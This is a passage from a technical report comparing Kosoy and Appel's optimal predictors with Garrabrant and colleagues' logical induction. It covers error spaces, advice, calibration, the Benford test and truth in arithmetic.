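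The disadvantage is that F_uni is not closed under square roots. It contains 1/(log log j)², but not 1/log log j, for which the sum up to J grows like log log log J. Kosoy and Appel bound the calibration error by the square root of a function in the space, so the guarantee for calibration is weaker. With a single measure and an interval that contains a fixed share of the predictions, the squares of the calibration errors have a finite sum, but the errors may not.

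Another possible repair is to use Kosoy's error space of 30 September. For questions of size k, it averages δ(k, j) over budgets j up to 2^((log k)^φ(k)), where φ(k) grows without limit, and the average must shrink faster than some negative power of φ(k). The weight of each j is log log(j + 1) − log log j, the distance from j to j + 1 on the log log scale. A short spike before a drop hardly affects this average. The October version replaced the average with a bound at each j, which a short spike can violate.

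The same idea works for a single measure. Let A(J) be the average of δ(j) over 2 ≤ j < J with these weights, and take the space of all δ for which (log log J)ᵃ · A(J) tends to 0 for some a > 0. The total gain is at most log m, so the average gain is at most log m/log log J. The predictor of Theorem 9 is therefore optimal. The space is closed under square roots, because the average of √δ is at most the square root of the average of δ. It also meets Kosoy's other conditions for an error space, so the eight rules apply in their original form. The search of Theorem 10 is also optimal here, even with generators that are only as accurate as the October post requires.

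However, optimality is a weaker claim in the averaged space, because that space contains both F_uni and the October space. F_uni is the stricter standard for some simple measures. For example, a lookup table whose error falls like 1/log log j is good enough for the October space and the averaged space, but under F_uni it is worse than any predictor that can compute the answers.

Fairly large differences in computing time don't matter in any of these spaces. Kosoy and Appel show that a function counts as completely certain in F_uni if an algorithm can compute it in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)ᵐ) steps for some m. Replacing log j with its mth power multiplies log log j by m. This stretches the error curve horizontally by a fixed factor, so a finite area under it stays finite.

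### Predictors without uncomputable advice

Theorem 5.2 is the paper's version of the search algorithm. Kosoy and Appel replace the generator with a sampler whose answers can be noisy, as long as they are right on average. If f(x) is 0.7, for example, the sampler may answer 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise. For any program h and noisy answer t,

E[(h − t)²] = E[(h − f)²] + E[(f − t)²].

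The last term is the same for every program, so noise does not change which program is best. Kosoy had earlier withdrawn some examples of problems with generators because they met only a weaker condition, but expected this condition to be enough too.

The new version also needs far fewer samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound on the probability of a large deviation than Chebyshev's, so about 2(log j)² samples are enough for answers between 0 and 1. At j = 2⁴⁰, that is 3,200 samples per program instead of 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴). The averages are less precise, with a tolerance of 1/√(log j), or 0.16 at this level, which still shrinks fast enough for F_uni.

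The sampler's error has to be in a smaller space, F_mon. A function δ is in F_mon if F_uni contains the function that gives, for each j, the largest value of δ at j or above. This rules out a sampler that is accurate at most levels but occasionally very inaccurate. These largest values never increase with j, so with a single measure Proposition 3 does apply to them, and log log j · δ(j) tends to 0. An error of 1/(log log j)² is small enough, but 1/log log j is too large.

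If the sampler needs no advice, the predictor needs none either, and it is still optimal compared with predictors that use logarithmic advice. Kosoy and Appel describe the problems that have such samplers, very roughly, as an average-case analogue of NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both yes and no answers have short proofs that are easy to check. With a hard-core bit, the key x is such a proof, because anyone who has x can compute g(x) and b(x).

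Some problems have no optimal predictor without advice. Kosoy and Appel consider families in which every question of size k has the same answer. A predictor that is optimal among algorithms without advice is also optimal compared with algorithms that have a constant amount of it. One bit of advice can give the answer to every question of size k, so an optimal predictor without advice must be nearly perfect. This is impossible if the sequence of answers is too hard to compute. In F_uni, no such predictor exists if no randomised algorithm can compute the sequence in quasi-polynomial time with a bounded probability of error.

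A single measure has no size parameter, but uncomputable questions lead to a similar result. The earlier argument with finite tables needs no advice, so an optimal predictor's error must still tend to 0 if the margins do. Its average guess on every string of positive weight must then converge to the right answer. A predictor can achieve this for the question whether program x halts by running x for j steps and guessing "no" unless it has halted. For the question whether x halts on every input, no computable sequence of guesses converges to the right answer for every x, so this problem has no optimal predictor without advice if μ gives every program positive weight. The same is true in F_uni and the averaged space, where the argument uses averages of the guesses over j.

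## How the approach relates to logical induction

Some problems have no optimal predictor without uncomputable advice. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, September 2016), which appeared eleven months after Kosoy's post on global measures, presents a different theory of logical uncertainty that needs no advice. It describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day by day.

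The two groups of researchers hardly discuss each other's work. Garrabrant and colleagues thank Kosoy in their acknowledgements but cite none of Kosoy's work. Kosoy and Appel thank Garrabrant and cite one of his earlier papers, but not *Logical Induction*. The comparisons below are therefore this report's own, except where a source is named.

### Prices for every sentence

The algorithm learns from a deductive process, a computable procedure that produces a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n, with the set growing over time. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the algorithm sets a price Vₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

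Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is an algorithm that writes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so an order cannot jump from a purchase to a sale when a price changes slightly. Without this condition, there might be no suitable prices. For example, let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. A trader with continuous orders that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

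A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. To value a trader's shares on day n, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that is consistent with Dₙ in propositional logic. Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence enters the deductive process on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and it gains 50 cents on every later share.

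A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Roughly, their algorithm merges more and more traders into one, and each day finds prices at which this combined trader would gain nothing by trading.

### What the prices guarantee

To prove that an inductor has some property, one describes a trader that would exploit any market without it. For example, if the price of φ kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying below 40 and selling above 60. So every price converges to a limit, V∞(φ). By similar arguments, the limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and V∞(φ or ψ) = V∞(φ) + V∞(ψ) if the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true. The limiting prices therefore define a probability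 distribution over the consistent ways of deciding every sentence.

An algorithm that waited for proofs could also end up certain of every theorem, but a logical inductor becomes confident of them sooner. If some algorithm can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, taking time polynomial in n for φₙ, then Vₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, tends to 1 however long the proofs are. For instance, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the nth case, but may take far longer than n days. The inductor still assigns the nth case a probability close to 1 on day n, once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

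Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a qualified sense. If infinitely many sentences in a sequence that the axioms can decide are priced between a and b, and the proportion of these that are true converges, then its limit lies between a and b. The proportion may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence divided into blocks of one sentence, then ten, then a hundred and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether some very late digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but it looks badly calibrated after a billion true sentences in a row.

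Advice removes this difficulty for Kosoy's predictors. The first ten blocks contain 1,111,111,111 sentences, but ten bits of advice are enough to encode all their answers. In the family version, if the questions of size k are drawn uniformly from the first k sentences, the number of bits needed grows only like log k, so an optimal predictor with logarithmic advice must answer nearly all the questions correctly.

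### Two ways of averaging the same bets

| | Optimal predictor, single measure | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | f(x), for strings x drawn from μ | Every sentence of a formal language |
| Standard | No efficient rival has a noticeably smaller mean squared error | No efficient trader exploits the prices |
| Source of learning | Advice, or a generator's questions and answers | Theorems that arrive over time |
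| Guarantee | On average over μ | Along every efficiently computable sequence of sentences |
| Computability | Polynomial time, but the advice may be uncomputable | Computable, but very slow |
| Index | Resource parameter j | Day n |

The two standards are closer than they look. Suppose that a trader buys S(x) shares in the answer to x at the price Pⱼ(x), and that each share pays f(x). The trader's average profit is

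E[S(x)(f(x) − Pⱼ(x))].

By the orthogonality property, if P is optimal, the absolute value of this average is in Δ for every efficient S. So an efficient trader can make only a negligible average profit against P.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about a weighted average of an inductor's errors:

Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, summed over i ≤ n.

Here tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum, and can depend continuously on the prices. If an efficient algorithm can produce the sentences and the rule for the weights, and this average converges as n grows, its limit is 0.

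Kosoy's average runs over all questions at one level j, while the average for an inductor runs over days. As a result, an optimal predictor can neglect rare questions in a way that a logical inductor cannot. Suppose that μ gives weight 1/(n(n + 1)) to φₙ, that every φₙ is a theorem, and that one can read n off the sentence. The constant 1 is then a perfect predictor. A predictor that answers 1 if n ≤ log j and 0 otherwise has a mean squared error of less than 1/log j, which is small enough for it to be optimal in all the error spaces used for the existence theorems. Yet at level n it always gives φₙ a probability of 0, whereas an inductor's price for φₙ on day n has to approach 1 as n grows.

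Estimates improve with j in Kosoy's approach and with the day in logical induction. The different levels of a predictor are independent of one another, but traders carry shares from day to day, and the proof that prices converge depends on this. A predictor and its rivals all run in time polynomial in j, whereas in logical induction the polynomial limit applies only to the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal".

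Neither theory guarantees anything at a particular value of its index. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if one set all its prices to 0 on day 23. Similarly, an optimal predictor stays optimal if one makes its answers wrong at a single level.

### Truth in arithmetic

Let μ give every sentence of arithmetic a positive weight, with the total weight of sentences longer than n falling like 1/n. Let f(x) be 1 if x is true of the whole numbers and 0 if it is false. With this μ, a table of answers in the advice is an optimal predictor in the October error space, and the mean squared error of every optimal predictor tends to 0. Since each sentence contributes its own squared error times its weight,

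E[(Pⱼ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ (mean squared error at level j) / μ(x).

The estimate for every sentence therefore converges to the truth. For instance, once the mean squared error falls to 0.00001, the typical error on a sentence of weight 0.001 is at most 0.1. The estimates converge even for sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

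A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the sentence's price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, accumulating unlimited shares for no more than $1 in total. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, some consistent assignment always values each share at $1, so the trader's possible gains would be unbounded. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from tending to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit stays at least C·2^(−κ) away from 0 and 1, where κ is essentially the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant.

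This difference comes from the use of advice. Arithmetical sentences include all those of the form "program x halts on every input", so truth in arithmetic has no optimal predictor without advice. A computable logical inductor can exist because the standard it must meet depends only on what the axioms prove or rule out.

The limits imposed by computability are clearest for universal statements. Suppose a program runs forever but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does. For every n, the deductive process eventually contains the theorem that the program is still running after n steps, but the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the program never halts" still converges to a limit below 1. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of a universal statement as it sees all the examples. An optimal predictor with advice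 does both here, but it is not computable.

If f(x) is 1 for provable sentences instead of true ones, a predictor can converge without advice by searching for longer and longer proofs and answering 0 until it finds one. This predictor gives 0 for both an undecidable sentence and its negation, whereas a logical inductor's limiting probabilities for the two add up to 1.

### The Benford test

In 2015 Garrabrant and several co-authors proposed a test for methods that assign probabilities to questions whose answers show no usable pattern. By Benford's law, the numbers in many collections begin with the digit 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2). The test uses a sequence that starts with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the later numbers are far larger. A method passes if its probability for "the nth number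 begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This is the right answer if no fast algorithm can predict the first digits better.

The general version covers any answers that look like tosses of a biased coin to every algorithm within some time limit. If a program W picks out m questions, the proportion of yes answers among them must be within a constant times

|W|·√(log log m / m)

of a fixed number α, where |W| is the length of the program. Apart from the factor |W|, this is about how far the frequency of heads strays in m tosses of a real coin.

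Kosoy's result that optimal predictor schemes give approximately α on such a pattern follows from this bound. Let the questions be strings of k bits, all equally likely, and let A be an efficient algorithm that outputs 1 for a share q of them and 0 for the rest. Then m = q·2ᵏ. Multiplying the bound above by q shows that |E[(f − α)A]| is at most a constant times

|A|·√(log k)·2^(−k/2).

For k = 100, the last factor is about 10⁻¹⁵. This is the orthogonality property for the constant predictor α, but only for algorithms that output 0 or 1. Kosoy extends it to any S(x) between 0 and 1 by writing S as an average, over all thresholds t, of the yes-or-no tests "S(x) > t". Therefore α is optimal, and by uniqueness every optimal predictor scheme is close to it on average. The result applies only to budgets within the pattern's time limit, because a larger budget might be enough to compute the answers.

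The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is about individual sentences. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true ones tends to p under every weighting of the kind described above. If an efficient algorithm can write down such a sequence, the price Vₙ(φₙ) tends to p. If the price instead kept falling below p − ε, a trader could buy at those times while never holding more than one unresolved share. About a proportion p of the shares would pay $1, and each would cost at most p − ε/2. After N purchases, for large N, the trader would be worth at least εN/4 − 1 dollars in every consistent assignment. With ε = 0.1 and N = 4,000, this is $99.

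Kosoy's result needs a family of measures. Under a single measure, if the margins tend to 0, so does the error of every optimal predictor. This rules out a yes-or-no pattern with α = 0.301, for which the constant 0.301 would be optimal with a mean squared error of about 0.21. Logical induction resembles the family version in this respect, because the day n acts as both the size of the question and the budget. A harder sentence arrives each day, and the price of the current day's sentence can stay near 30% forever, even though the price of each individual sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1.

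### Which sentences deserve a probability

A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" may never be settled. Kosoy and Appel extend their doubt about this statement to the continuum hypothesis, which they consider a worse case. The hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and there is no direct way to check it.

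Kosoy concedes that assigning probabilities to all logical sentences would apply much more broadly than most of the examples Kosoy gives, but objects that some earlier proposals require very long or even impossible computations and that the others have much weaker properties than one expects of probabilities. Logical inductors have strong properties, so only the objection about computation clearly applies to them.

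The definition of exploitation partly answers the worry about endless bets. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences φ and ψ such that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in the deductive process, the shares are worth at least $10 in every consistent assignment, even though neither bet is ever settled. A trader could exploit a market whose prices kept allowing this.

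This explains why probabilities of 20% and 30% cannot both be right, but not why 60% would be better than 40% for φ alone. The theorems keep the price of an undecidable sentence away from 0 and 1 and consistent with other prices, but they do not single out a value, so Kosoy and Appel's doubt remains on this point. Their doubt is about what such a probability means, since their own definitions allow f to be truth in arithmetic.

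Logical induction also applies more widely in that it needs no measure μ and covers sentences about the inductor's own prices. If the infinitely many axioms of set theory are consistent, the limiting prices also give a positive probability to all of them being true together. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that there is no computable bound on how long an inductor takes to converge.

Neither theory fully handles questions about what would follow from a falsehood. Until the deductive process rules out that Fermat's last theorem is false, a logical inductor's prices have to allow for that possibility, and its probabilities conditional on the theorem being false may be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues do not guarantee that they are, and in the limit the condition has probability 0. Kosoy and Appel prove a theorem about such conditional estimates, but it requires that the estimated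 probability of the condition not become too small.

### Betting without logic

Kosoy (2017) later used the method of logical induction for a different problem in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, where a forecaster sees a sequence of observations and predicts the rest. The process behind the observations may be too complex to model in full but still have simple features. For instance, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the other bits follow no known rule. An incomplete model describes only such a feature. Formally, it is a convex set of probability measures, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

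Gamblers replace the traders of logical induction and bet against the forecaster. Suppose a noisy sensor has three possible readings and, 30% of the time, shows one of them at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. If the forecaster gives one reading only 4%, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a share that pays $1 if that reading appears, and expect to gain at least 6 cents under every measure in the model. Because the model is a convex set of measures, a profitable bet of this kind exists whenever the forecast lies outside the model's closure.

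The forecaster chooses forecasts at which the gamblers together make no net profit, so each gambler can win only a bounded amount. Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of incomplete models that meet a technical condition, one forecaster converges with probability 1 to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. MIRI presented the result in 2018 as evidence that the methods of logical induction are useful for prediction problems unrelated to logic. Unlike the work on optimal predictors, the paper does not analyse computing time.

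Kosoy has since credited logical induction with encouraging a move from purely Bayesian models to incomplete ones, but does not think that logic is the important part. In Kosoy's view, an agent could learn about computations by running programs for a limited time, and proving theorems about programs too slow to run would add nothing tractable beyond what a simpler approach offers. One counterargument is that mathematicians judge how likely unproved statements are, and logical induction describes what it means to do this well, even if the algorithm is far too slow to use.
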